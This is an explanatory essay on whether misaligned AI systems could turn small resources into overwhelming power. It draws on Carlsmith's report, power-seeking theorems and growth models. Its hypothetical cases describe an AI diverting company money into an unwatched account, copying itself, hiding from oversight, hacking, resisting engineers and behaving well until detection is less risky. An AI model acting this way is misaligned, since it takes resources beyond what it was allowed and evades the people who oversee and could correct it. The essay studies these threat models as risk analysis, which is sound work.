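# Self-reinforcing accumulation of power by misaligned AI systems

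## The claim that power gained by an AI leads to more power

Self-reinforcing accumulation of power occurs when an actor repeatedly uses the power it has to gain more. Many writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that an AI system with the wrong objectives could do this. The system might start with very little, such as some money, computing power or the trust of a few people, and keep adding to it until humans could no longer stop it. Power here means the ability to achieve one's aims. It can come from resources, capability (such as skill at research or hacking) or influence over others.

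Money is the simplest example. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of an online shop, and the system moves $1,000 into an account that nobody checks. It uses the money to rent computers and run a second copy of itself, which sells programming work over the internet. At the end of the month, the account holds $1,200 after rent, and the system repeats the process with more computers. At 20% a month, the $1,000 would grow to about $8,900 after a year, pass $1 million early in the fourth year, and pass $1 billion a little over three years after that. This growth requires only a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its next input, so the system doesn't have to become more intelligent.

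The AI system's growth might not continue. Customers for programming work might run out, or an accountant might find the account. Even if the growth continues, other people can rent computers too. A software firm that starts with $1 million and also grows at 20% a month stays a thousand times as rich as the AI system. So even if power leads to more power, it may still be an open question who ends up in charge.

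### Carlsmith's version

Much of the later literature draws on *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith argues from six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) versions that seek power in unintended ways will be much easier to build than versions that don't, and will still look attractive enough to deploy; (4) some of these will seek power on a scale that causes more than $1 trillion of damage; (5) some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe.

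An AI system engages in misaligned power-seeking when it gains or keeps power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. In Carlsmith's example of misaligned behaviour that falls outside this definition, a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. This could be very harmful, but the harm is limited to the grid. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan the supply better, or resisted the engineers who came to take the grid back. Disempowerment means that nearly all humans permanently lose the ability to decide their collective future.

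In section 4.4.3, Carlsmith claims that power gained by an AI leads to more power, as part of explaining why mistakes with misaligned power-seeking systems would be harder to recover from than mistakes with other technology. The damage from a bridge failure or plane crash is limited and stays where it is, while an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory spreads and gets harder to contain. Carlsmith thinks these AI systems are more like the virus, because they would use their abilities, perhaps including the ability to copy themselves, to gain power, and "may become more and more difficult to stop as their power grows". A laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can simply shut it down, but a system that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world could be very hard to get rid of. Most technologies became safe through trial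 and error, which works badly when the damage from a single error can keep growing while people are still learning from it.

Joseph Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" states the claim in one sentence, qualified with "may", and doesn't defend it separately. Yet the argument relies heavily on it to get from $1 trillion of damage (roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, by his reckoning) to the disempowerment of everyone. Carlsmith gives that step a 40% probability if all the earlier premises are true, so he expects misaligned power-seeking that reaches the trillion-dollar scale to stop short of full disempowerment more than half the time. Multiplying his first four probabilities gives about a 13.5% chance of reaching that scale by 2070. His estimate for the whole argument was about 5% in 2021, and he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He describes all such numbers as subjective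 and unstable.

The comparison with a virus gives the claim only limited support. Epidemics get harder to contain as they grow, but they also end, because the virus runs out of people to infect or people change how they live. A virus also has no opponents that grow by the same means, whereas an AI system that makes money has many rivals doing the same. But the comparison understates the danger in one respect. As Carlsmith points out, a pathogen isn't an intelligent agent, and a capable AI system could actively work against the people trying to contain it.

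### Five premises

It is close to a truism that power helps in getting more power. Carlsmith writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", and getting more power is an objective like any other. The claim that matters for catastrophic risk is a good deal stronger. Carlsmith doesn't break it into parts, but it needs all of the following:

1. Power of one kind can be turned into power of other kinds.
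2. The loop is strong enough to keep going.
3. The AI system's loop outpaces everyone else's.
4. Neither diminishing returns nor opposition stops it first.
5. All of this holds even from a small start.

Conversion between kinds of power matters because a system that could only turn money into more money would end up rich but not in control. Carlsmith lists things that a system might try to obtain along the way, including hired human labour, automated factories, political influence and new technology. Some of these exchanges look easy, since anyone can rent a computer, but others look harder. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, and new science can require laboratories and physical experiments, which take time and are difficult to hide.

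Carlsmith is more cautious about whether a loop keeps going than the virus comparison suggests. He notes that feedback loops can "peter out", and that anyone who assumes they will explode needs to justify that assumption. He is writing about AI speeding up AI progress, but the point applies equally to money or influence. The shop's 20% a month, for example, was an assumption. If the return fell a little each time the business grew, a business started with the same $1,000 might level off at the income of a modest software firm.

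To take over, a misaligned AI system would have to gain power faster than everyone else, which is easy to overlook when a story about a takeover follows one system and ignores changes in the rest of the world. Self-reinforcement alone favours whoever already has the most power, which today means humans and their companies and governments. Carlsmith adds that a system could far outperform the best individual workers and still lose to the best human organisations, which would have the best technology available, including AI systems that do what their users want. There must therefore be a specific reason why a misaligned system would grow faster, and he mentions a few candidates. One is that copies of the same system may coordinate and share information far better than groups of people do. Another is that cautious developers will fall behind reckless ones if making an AI system safe also makes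 it weaker or more expensive.

An AI that gains power can provoke opposition because power is often relative. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) observes that many types of power, such as military power, are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper treats this as a reason for worry because humans would use whatever power they have to disable a misaligned system, which gives the system an incentive to take that power away. But the same fact gives humans a strong reason to act as soon as they notice the system gaining power. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how early they notice and how much the system already controls.

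An AI system needs to accumulate power only if it starts with little. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons why AI systems might obtain power: they might have abilities far beyond those of any human, there might be enormous numbers of them because software is easy to copy, or humans might hand over power because the systems are useful. At the extreme, any of these could give AI systems a great deal of power without much self-reinforcing accumulation. The argument from accumulation matters most where none of them holds to that degree. The system is also most vulnerable there, because it still has little more than a Bitcoin wallet and one observant engineer is enough to stop it.

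The claim requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the claim would have about a one in three chance. Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the total regardless of the argument's merits. People may also treat the steps as less connected than they are, because they find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have turned out true. For example, if AI systems grow faster than every human organisation, human opposition will probably also come too late.

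### Neighbouring claims

The oldest part of this literature is about motive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a 2012 paper and his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that certain subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Ngo and colleagues apply it to systems trained with modern machine learning, and include earning money and manipulating other agents among the useful subgoals. If they are right, the system running the shop has a reason to take the $1,000, but this doesn't show whether it can turn the $1,000 into a million.

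Short summaries of the worry tend to combine two questions: why AI systems might seek power, and why they might succeed in getting it. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the concern as being that artificial agents may aim to acquire power "and in the process" disempower humanity permanently. The quoted phrase is the description's only reference to how this would happen. Bales and colleagues address the two questions separately, in that order.

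The claim is also distinct from the prediction that AI systems will improve themselves explosively, which Bales and colleagues treat as a separate argument, the Singularity Hypothesis. Self-improvement is one of several ways that an AI's power could lead to more power. The system running the shop got richer without getting any better at programming, and it could keep getting richer even if self-improvement didn't work. A burst of self-improvement also doesn't by itself put anyone in control of a factory or a government, so the system would still have to convert its new abilities into other kinds of power.

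A few humans might also use AI to gain power for themselves. Carlsmith leaves out scenarios in which AI empowers the wrong people, and Bales and colleagues set malicious misuse aside without suggesting that it is a smaller risk. Excluding these cases is reasonable, but the loops are the same whether humans or misaligned AI systems run them. A criminal gang can earn as much from a rented computer as a misaligned AI system can. Evidence that a loop works is therefore usually evidence that humans could run it too, and doesn't by itself show that the AI system would gain an advantage over humans.

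### One dominant system or many

Bostrom's book popularized a scenario in which a single AI system pulls far ahead of everyone else and takes over. To do this, the system would need what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Discussions of this scenario often assume a rapid "take-off", the transition from moderately advanced AI to much more capable AI.

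Carlsmith points out that a take-off could be fast without breaking from earlier trends, or could happen without leaving any one actor far ahead, and that it could be fast or surprising without a system that improves itself. He thinks serious risks could arise without any of these features. A fast take-off would make matters worse because people would have less time to learn from failures and respond to them, and a lead of a few months would translate into a larger gap in ability. But a slow feedback loop could also create serious risks if nobody managed to interrupt it.

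Humans could lose power to AI systems without any single system taking all of it. Carlsmith gives the example of chimpanzees, which are powerless compared with humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. Many AI systems of similar ability, competing and cooperating in complicated ways, could leave humans in the same position. Ngo and colleagues report that some researchers expect a few systems to invent and deploy weapons far better than anything humans control, while many others worry that humans will gradually lose control as they delegate decisions to millions or billions of copies of AI systems.

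If there are many AI systems, the claim doesn't require any single one to outgrow humanity, only that they do so together. But they would also compete with one another, so one system's gains might come from another system instead of from humans. The human position seems "tenuous" to Carlsmith if basically all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and also drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

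If humans failed to stop such systems, they might still reach a compromise and share power with them. Carlsmith doubts that this would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have the incentive and the opportunity to increase their share. The point of no return, after which humans can no longer prevent disempowerment, matters most for the argument. If one system dominates, this point comes at the latest when that system obtains a decisive strategic advantage, but if there are many, it could come without any of them having one. People might not notice it in either case. Carlsmith describes systems that keep behaving well long after deployment, because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk of detection, and that stop only once other misaligned systems have caused enough disorder in human society.

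## Kinds of power and how one is turned into another

An AI system can use its capability (what it can do), resources (what it controls) and influence (whom it can get to act) to pursue its goal, invest them in getting more, or lose them. Only the part it invests contributes to a feedback loop. If the system running the online shop spent its $1,200 on its goal, it would start the next month with no money.

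These kinds of power also differ in what happens when the system uses them. Money is gone once it is spent. A skill remains after use, although a particular security hole becomes useless once someone fixes it. Trust can grow with use, but one discovered theft can destroy it.

The shop's loop turns money into more money through several exchanges. A rental company accepts payment for computers, the computers run a second copy of the system, the copy writes programs, a customer pays for them, and the payment reaches an account that the system can draw on. If any one of these fails, the loop stops. An exchange can also fail partially. Suppose the system can't open a bank account and gives someone 20% of its takings to receive the money. It keeps $960 of its $1,200, so the business shrinks by 4% a month instead of growing by 20%, and after a year about $610 of the original $1,000 remains.

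### Eleven mechanisms

Carlsmith lists eleven factors that could decide whether a misaligned system's attempt to gain power succeeds. He offers them as illustrations, partly to show that seeking power is a long way from getting it. Rearranged as exchanges, the list looks roughly like this:

| Mechanism | What it takes | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | Computing power, data, trial and error | New or better skills |
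| Secrecy | Poorly monitored places, shell companies, false identities | Time before humans respond |
| Hacking | Skill at breaking into computers | Money, information, computing power, control of machines |
| Computing power | Money, stolen access, or chip factories | More copies, faster copies, newly trained systems |
| Financial resources | Something to sell or invest, theft, or sway over rich people | The means to buy most other things |
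| Automated infrastructure | Control of factories, laboratories, vehicles or power grids | Physical work without human help |
| Human labour | Pay, promises, persuasion or threats | Physical work, including illegal work |
| Social influence | Persuasive content, lobbying, support for particular politicians or firms | Favourable laws, weaker monitoring, allies |
| Technology development | Laboratories, workers, experiments, time | Better hardware, manufacturing or weapons |
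| Coordination | Copies or other systems that share information | Joint action on a larger scale |
| Destructive capacity | Weapons, or control over what humans need to survive | Threats, and weaker opponents |

A system that has money or computing power can try to turn it into many other kinds of power. Hacking needs little apart from skill, so it is a natural first step for a system that owns nothing. Secrecy and coordination protect and increase what a system gains by other means, though they produce no resources themselves. Destructive capacity mostly reduces other people's power, although a system can also use threats to extract labour or concessions. Carlsmith notes that a system's main route to power could equally be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services.

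A software system needs automated infrastructure or human labour to do anything physical. Carlsmith expects automated infrastructure to be much easier for it to control, and thinks general-purpose robots and flexible automated manufacturing would matter most. Where these are scarce, the system has to pay, persuade or frighten people, any of whom might refuse or report it. Its ability to turn other kinds of power into physical power therefore depends on how automated the economy is, as well as on its intelligence.

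A system's abilities also have to suit its route to power. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a great hacker who writes badly is less threatening when trying to gain power through journalism than when breaking into computers.

### Power that doesn't convert

Stolen money is worth only what other people will give for it. If a thief steals $5 million in banknotes after the bank has recorded their serial numbers, any shop that takes a note could lead the police to him, so he may have to sell the notes for a fraction of their value to someone willing to take the risk. An AI system with stolen cryptocurrency would have the same problem if exchanges refused to change it into dollars, unless it could find a computer rental company that accepted the coins directly.

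A trusted official can have a lot of influence but few resources of his own. A purchasing officer might approve $50 million of spending a year while living on a salary of $70,000. His influence comes with the job. He could steer a contract to a friend or take a bribe, but he could lose his job for either, and his influence with it. An AI system that handles a company's purchasing is in a similar position, except that it doesn't even have a salary to invest. It can't easily turn its authority into resources of its own without anyone noticing. It could still do a great deal of harm without accumulating anything, for example if it wanted one particular contract signed.

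A capable system does not necessarily have power, just as a brilliant adviser has no influence if nobody consults them. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are abilities far beyond what exists today, from "superpowers", which are abilities far beyond those of one's opponents at the time. Carlsmith cites Drexler when he argues that success depends on the opposition as well as on absolute capability. For example, a system that could break into any computer of 2021 might still fail against the defences of its own time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people can build very capable systems without giving them much power.

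The reply is that people will give capable systems access because the systems are useful. Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees much more intelligent than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees would seize power if that got them more of either. But they can design vaccines, cure cancer, and plan election campaigns and military strategy. A pandemic would create strong pressure to use them. Anyone who declined to use them might lose a senate race or fall behind a competitor, so more and more people would use them in ways that gave the chimpanzees influence over the world.

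This reply answers much of the objection, since companies probably wouldn't pay for brilliant advisers and then never consult them. But deployment mostly puts a system in the position of an official, whose employer grants access for a task and can take it away. The reply also applies to every useful system, including those that do what their users want. A misaligned system would still have to turn its access into power that humans couldn't withdraw.

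### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, since an agent with more options is more likely to have a good one. Turner, Smith and colleagues make this idea precise in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), where they prove that, for many different goals, an agent would prefer positions that keep its options open. Their theorems don't describe how an agent's power could grow.

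In their model, an agent moves around a fixed map of states, each of which gives it some reward. In a simple example, the agent can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right that offers more choices. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, V is the most reward the agent could collect from there onwards, and γ is how much it values a reward one step later compared with a reward now. E averages over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the present reward, which the agent can't change, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

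Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down must stay in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average reward. In the right-hand room it can settle in the better of two states, so its power is 2/3. With ten such states its power would be 10/11, and it can never exceed 1. The agent can gain power by moving to a different position, but the map fixes how much power each position gives.

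Turner and colleagues define what agents "tend" to do by taking any set of rewards and shuffling which state gets which reward. For at least half of the shuffles, avoiding shutdown gives an agent the highest long-run average reward. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli find that the share is at least three-quarters in a similar toy example. They add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

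Representing the online shop in this model would require a map on which a system with $1,000 this month can have $1,200 next month. It might then follow that most goals favour moving to the $1,200 state, but the growth would be an assumption built into the map. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents that care about the future almost as much as the present tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

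An earlier model, described by Thorstad, does let resources grow. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divide a universe into regions where an agent can spend resources and sometimes get more back. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns at least what the agent put in, and sometimes more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent indifferent to a region will strip it of resources if a cheap lunch there lets it do better elsewhere. But the theorem assumes that the cheap lunch exists, and their worked example has no growth. In that example, the agent gains one unit of energy by destroying one useful bit of information and spends one unit to create another, so it can move resources around but can't increase the total.

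Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that a preference for keeping options open is also weak evidence about motive, because an agent could value its options, as humans do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffles of the rewards favour going there, so designers could remove the danger by offering it. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, but then the number of states on each side is also weak evidence about whether it would avoid shutdown.

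This seems right as an objection to counting states. It is weaker against the informal argument that money is useful for many goals, because that argument depends on what money can buy.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* studies agents with random desires and finds that they lean towards choices that leave less to chance and preserve their present desires. Thorstad reports a third tendency, towards keeping options open, but also reports Gallow's point that disempowering humans could close options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The list of mechanisms gives this point some support, because people who can work, trade and extend trust help a system convert one kind of power into another. A system that removed them too early would lose some of its options.

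Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power more generally, as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If a position widens this range in every direction, an agent with randomly chosen goals will almost certainly prefer it, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. More money, energy or computing power might have this effect, although he says that treating them this way is a considerable idealisation.

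Many positions can't be ranked without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney proves this with a choice between two abilities, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. The first ability lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first ability, which guarantees success, while the second succeeds 11 times in 12. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%.

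The same difficulty arises with money, skill and trust. A system that steals from its employer gains money and risks losing trust, and whether this makes it more powerful depends on what it's trying to do. Anyone who says that a system's power is growing at a certain rate has to measure that power in something, such as dollars, and show that the system can convert it into the other things it needs.

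One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to anyone who asked for different toppings, so each has complete power over the order. He expects power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others.

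Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would tempt almost any agent. It may predict little in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope to gain that much. A system with $1,000 in an unwatched account would have a good chance of near-absolute power only if it could increase its power enormously by using what it had to gain more. The case for expecting it to seek control over humanity therefore depends partly on whether this feedback loop would work.

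## When a feedback loop accelerates, levels off or dies out

Whether a feedback loop can turn a little power into a lot depends mostly on how its gains change as power grows. A simple equation describes this:

dP/dt = kP^a

P is an actor's power, in dollars or any other unit, and dP/dt is the rate at which it gains more, such as dollars a month. The constant k affects how fast the whole process runs. The exponent a is the loop strength, which is the percentage by which the rate of gain rises when power rises by 1%. Economists call it the total elasticity.

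If a is 0.5, an actor that doubles its power gains more power about 1.4 times as fast as before. Because its gains haven't doubled, its percentage growth rate falls by about 30%. If a is 1, the gains double too and the percentage growth rate stays the same, which is exponential growth. If a is 2, the gains quadruple and the percentage growth rate doubles.

Small differences in loop strength can matter a great deal. Suppose the AI system running the online shop starts with $1,000 and at first gains money at a rate of $200 a month:

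| Loop strength | Money after one year | Money after three years | Monthly growth rate after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,840 | $21,200 | 4% |
| 1 | $11,000 | $1.3 million | 20% |
| 1.1 | $15,600 | $338 million | 71% |

(With a loop strength of 1, the system has more after a year than the $8,900 in the original example because here it reinvests continuously instead of once a month.)

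At a loop strength of 0.5, the shop never stops growing but takes more than 25 years to reach $1 million. At 1.1, it has about 250 times as much money after three years as it would at 1, and in the 50th month the equation gives an infinite amount. The philosopher Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone who works with such models expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that an equation can describe part of a process well and then stop applying, just as exponential growth describes an animal population only until overcrowding sets in. He also warns that these models are extremely sensitive near the borderlines between kinds of growth, while measurements of AI are rough.

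### Two meanings of "self-reinforcing"

"Self-reinforcing" can mean that more power brings larger gains (a is above 0) or that more power brings faster percentage growth (a is above 1). A savings account with a fixed interest rate is self-reinforcing only in the first sense.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say that most technologies arguably involve feedback loops, but they reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for loops with a strength above 1. The chip industry has had a feedback loop for decades without accelerating by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. But Cunningham and colleagues report that the direct effect of past progress on new progress is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors,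 so steady progress there takes more and more research effort.

The claim that power leads to more power requires only the first meaning. So does the premise that the loop keeps going, as long as nothing takes power away. Carlsmith's claim that a misaligned system may become harder to stop as it gains power requires even less, because it could be true of a system that gained the same $200 every month.

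The second meaning matters when someone argues that a system's growth will speed up until people can no longer react. But growth that was fast from the start would have the same effect. At a steady 20% a month, the shop's $1,000 became $1 billion in a little over six years. Ord makes a similar point about AI research. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the curve kept its original shape.

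There is plenty of evidence that money helps to make money, but it supports only a loop strength above 0, and growth accelerates only if the loop strength is above 1. Whether the loop strength is above or below 1 also affects whether a small actor can catch up with larger rivals.

### Loops with several links

Most loops pass through several exchanges, each with its own elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues combine them by multiplying the elasticities along each path that leads from power to new gains, then adding the results.

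Suppose that 1% more money buys the shop's AI system 1.5% more computing power, because large customers get discounts. 1% more computing power produces only 0.8% more programs, because the copies sometimes duplicate one another's work. 1% more programs brings in only 0.5% more income, because the system has to cut its prices to sell them. The loop strength is 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is below 1, so the loop is too weak to accelerate despite the discounts.

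Now suppose money also pays for customer support, which improves the shop's reputation and raises the price of every program it sells. If 1% more money adds 0.5% to income through this path, the total loop strength is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Growth now accelerates, although neither path would be enough alone.

The second path adds its full 0.5 only because both paths affect the same sales, one by increasing the number of programs and the other by increasing the price of each. If the system ran two separate businesses that each brought in half of its income, with loop strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, 1% more money in each would raise its total income by only 0.55%. The rule still works, but each path has an extra link of 0.5, because a 1% rise in one business's income raises the total by 0.5%. So a long list of ways in which an AI system could gain power, such as Carlsmith's eleven mechanisms, doesn't show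 that its loop is strong, because the mechanisms would also have to make one another more effective.

One missing link, such as a bank account the system can't open, has an elasticity of 0, which makes the elasticity of the whole path 0.

Economists have mainly applied these methods to AI research. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) has one path through the share of research tasks that AI can do, and another through how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues include an economic path, in which higher output pays for further research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues build on this theory and tentatively estimate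 that the loops in AI research are still too weak to accelerate on their own.

The simple rule works when only one thing accumulates. If an AI system accumulates both money and skill, each can speed up the growth of the other. Suppose that 1% more money raises the rate at which the system gains money by 0.6% and the rate at which it gains skill by 0.5%, and that 1% more skill raises the rate of gaining skill by 0.6% and the rate of gaining money by 0.5%. If only money grew, each 1% increase would raise the rate of gaining money by just 0.6%, so growth would not accelerate. But if money and skill both rise by 1%, both rates rise by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates. The general method is to put these percentages, called elasticities, in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the quantities amplify one another overall. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue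 is above 1.

The same can happen when the quantities belong to different actors. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI research as a network of organisations and finds that the network can amplify its own progress even when no single organisation could do so alone. An advance at one laboratory can improve another's tools, and some of the benefit later returns to the first. Several misaligned AI systems that shared what they learned might therefore accelerate together when none could alone. But the same applies to human organisations that share their research.

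### Ceilings and thresholds

So far, nothing has taken power away from the system. In reality, the police might freeze one of its accounts, its equipment would wear out or become obsolete, and any money it spent on its final goal would be gone. If it loses a fixed share h of its power each month, the equation becomes

dP/dt = kP^a − hP

The system grows when its gains, kP^a, are larger than its losses, hP. The table compares a weak loop (a = 0.5, k = 1) with a strong one (a = 2, k = 0.001), when both lose 10% of their power each month:

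| Power | Monthly losses | Monthly gains, weak loop | Monthly gains, strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 5 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 150 | 15 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| 200 | 20 | 14.1 | 40 |

Both loops balance at 100, but power moves toward that level in the weak loop and away from it in the other. In the weak loop, a system with less power than 100 grows and one with more shrinks. A system that started with 1 would reach 50 after about 22 months and 90 after about 57 months, and it would never pass 100.

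The strong loop has a threshold at 100. A system that starts with 10 gains 0.1 and loses 1 in the first month, so it shrinks to about 3 after a year and 1 after two years. A system that starts with 150 doubles its power in about seven months, and the equation gives it infinite power after 11 months.

If a is exactly 1, there is no ceiling or threshold. The system grows exponentially if k is larger than h and shrinks if k is smaller, whatever its starting size. This is why the shop, which had been growing by 20% a month, began to shrink by 4% a month when someone else took a fifth of its takings.

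For any other loop strength, gains and losses balance at

P = (k/h)^(1/(1 − a))

The ceiling of a weak loop can be high. At a loop strength of 0.5, halving the losses raises the ceiling from 100 to 400. At 0.9, it raises the ceiling about a thousandfold. A misaligned system can therefore become dangerous without an accelerating loop if its ceiling is above the level of power at which humans can no longer stop it. By contrast, if humans could take 20% of the system's power each month instead of 10%, the ceiling at a loop strength of 0.5 would fall from 100 to 25. The strong loop's threshold would rise from 100 to 200, so a system that started with 150 would lose its power instead of gaining more.

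The threshold creates a problem for arguments that a system could start with very little power and end up growing explosively. The strongest loops are the ones in which a small start can fail. In the strong loop, a system with 10 gains 1% a month, far less than the 10% it loses, while a system with 150 gains 15%. In the weak loop, the system grows fastest in percentage terms when it is small, so it can start with almost nothing, but it stops at the ceiling. If a loop has the same strength at every size, and the system always loses the same share of its power, only a loop strength of 1 can allow both a start from almost nothing and unlimited growth, and at that strength growth never accelerates.

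A system might reduce its losses by hiding. If it lost only 0.5% of its power a month, the strong loop's threshold would fall from 100 to 5, so a system that started with 10 could grow. But it would grow very slowly at first, by about 0.5% a month, and would take more than ten years to reach 100. If people discovered it before then and began to take away 10% of its power a month, it would shrink. Alternatively, the system could start above the threshold, perhaps because it stole a very large sum or because people had given it a lot of authority. This could be very dangerous, but most of the system's power would come from the theft or the people, and the feedback loop would explain only what happened afterwards.

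### Delays

In the equation, every gain is immediately available to produce the next one, but real loops take time. The shop's customers might pay two months after they receive a program, for example, and a new chip factory can take years to build. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time one pass through a loop takes. In AI research, he expects it to range from seconds, for improvements to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology.

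Ord proves that power can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero, however much the system gains in each round. He illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to produce new chips. Computers would be 16 times as fast after three years and nine months, and their speed would then double every three months, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

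Burtsev finds a related limit in a model with a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for disease. It measures how much an improvement in AI helps later research relative to how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows with each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year, no matter how many researchers and computers are involved. Shortening the cycle to three months raises the limit to about 5.

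Delays may give people more time to notice a loop and interrupt it, but a slow start also makes it harder to tell what kind of loop it is. Burtsev points out that a process that has only just become self-amplifying can look like ordinary growth, and that growth can be fast without any self-amplification. For instance, if the shop's bank balance rises quickly because its owner keeps paying money in, the balance alone is weak evidence of the AI system's ability to gain more.

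### Changes in loop strength

Loop strength can fall as a system grows. Suppose that an AI system takes ten hours to write a program and the customer takes another ten hours to check it. At first, making the system write 1% faster speeds up the whole job by about 0.5%. Once the system writes ten times as fast, the job takes 11 hours, of which writing takes only one. Writing 1% faster then speeds up the whole job by only about 0.09%. The link between writing speed and the speed of the whole job is now much weaker, although the system is much better at programming.

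Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help more with some parts of AI development than with others, so the parts it helps least would eventually hold back the rest. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

A temporary acceleration can still have lasting effects. In Burtsev's scenarios, broadly competent AI arrives after 24 years if AI doesn't help with research. It arrives after about 21 years if AI helps, but too little for the process ever to amplify itself. It arrives after about 13 years if the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before broadly competent AI exists. Burtsev chose these numbers to show how the model behaves, so they aren't forecasts. A brief acceleration might give a misaligned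 system lasting power if the system gained control of something that humans couldn't take back.

Loop strength can also rise as a system grows. Suppose a system has both the weak and the strong loop from the table, as separate sources of power, and still loses 10% of its total each month. While it is small, almost all of its gains come from the weak loop, and its overall loop strength is close to 0.5. Once its power passes about 63, its overall loop strength is above 1. The system grows by at least 8.9% a month at every size, so one that starts with 10 keeps growing, even though it would have stopped at 100 with only the weak loop and shrunk towards zero with only the strong one. This is probably the best answer to the problem of small starts: an AI system could grow through modest means, such as selling programs, until it was large enough for a stronger loop to take over. But this only works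 if the system can grow large enough through the first loop. If selling programs brought in a tenth as much (k = 0.1), the weak loop's ceiling would be 1, and the system would stop growing just above that, far below the level where the strong loop could help.

Loop strength also depends on the unit used to measure power. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system. Each fixed gain in Elo multiplies a program's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so the odds have grown exponentially. The same progress fits a loop strength of 0 if P is the rating and 1 if P is the odds. Ord finds that the choice between many common measures doesn't affect whether growth heads towards infinity in a finite time, but it can affect whether growth counts as faster than exponential. A loop strength above 1 therefore applies only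 to a particular measure of power, and a system could accelerate by that measure without getting much closer to control over anything else.

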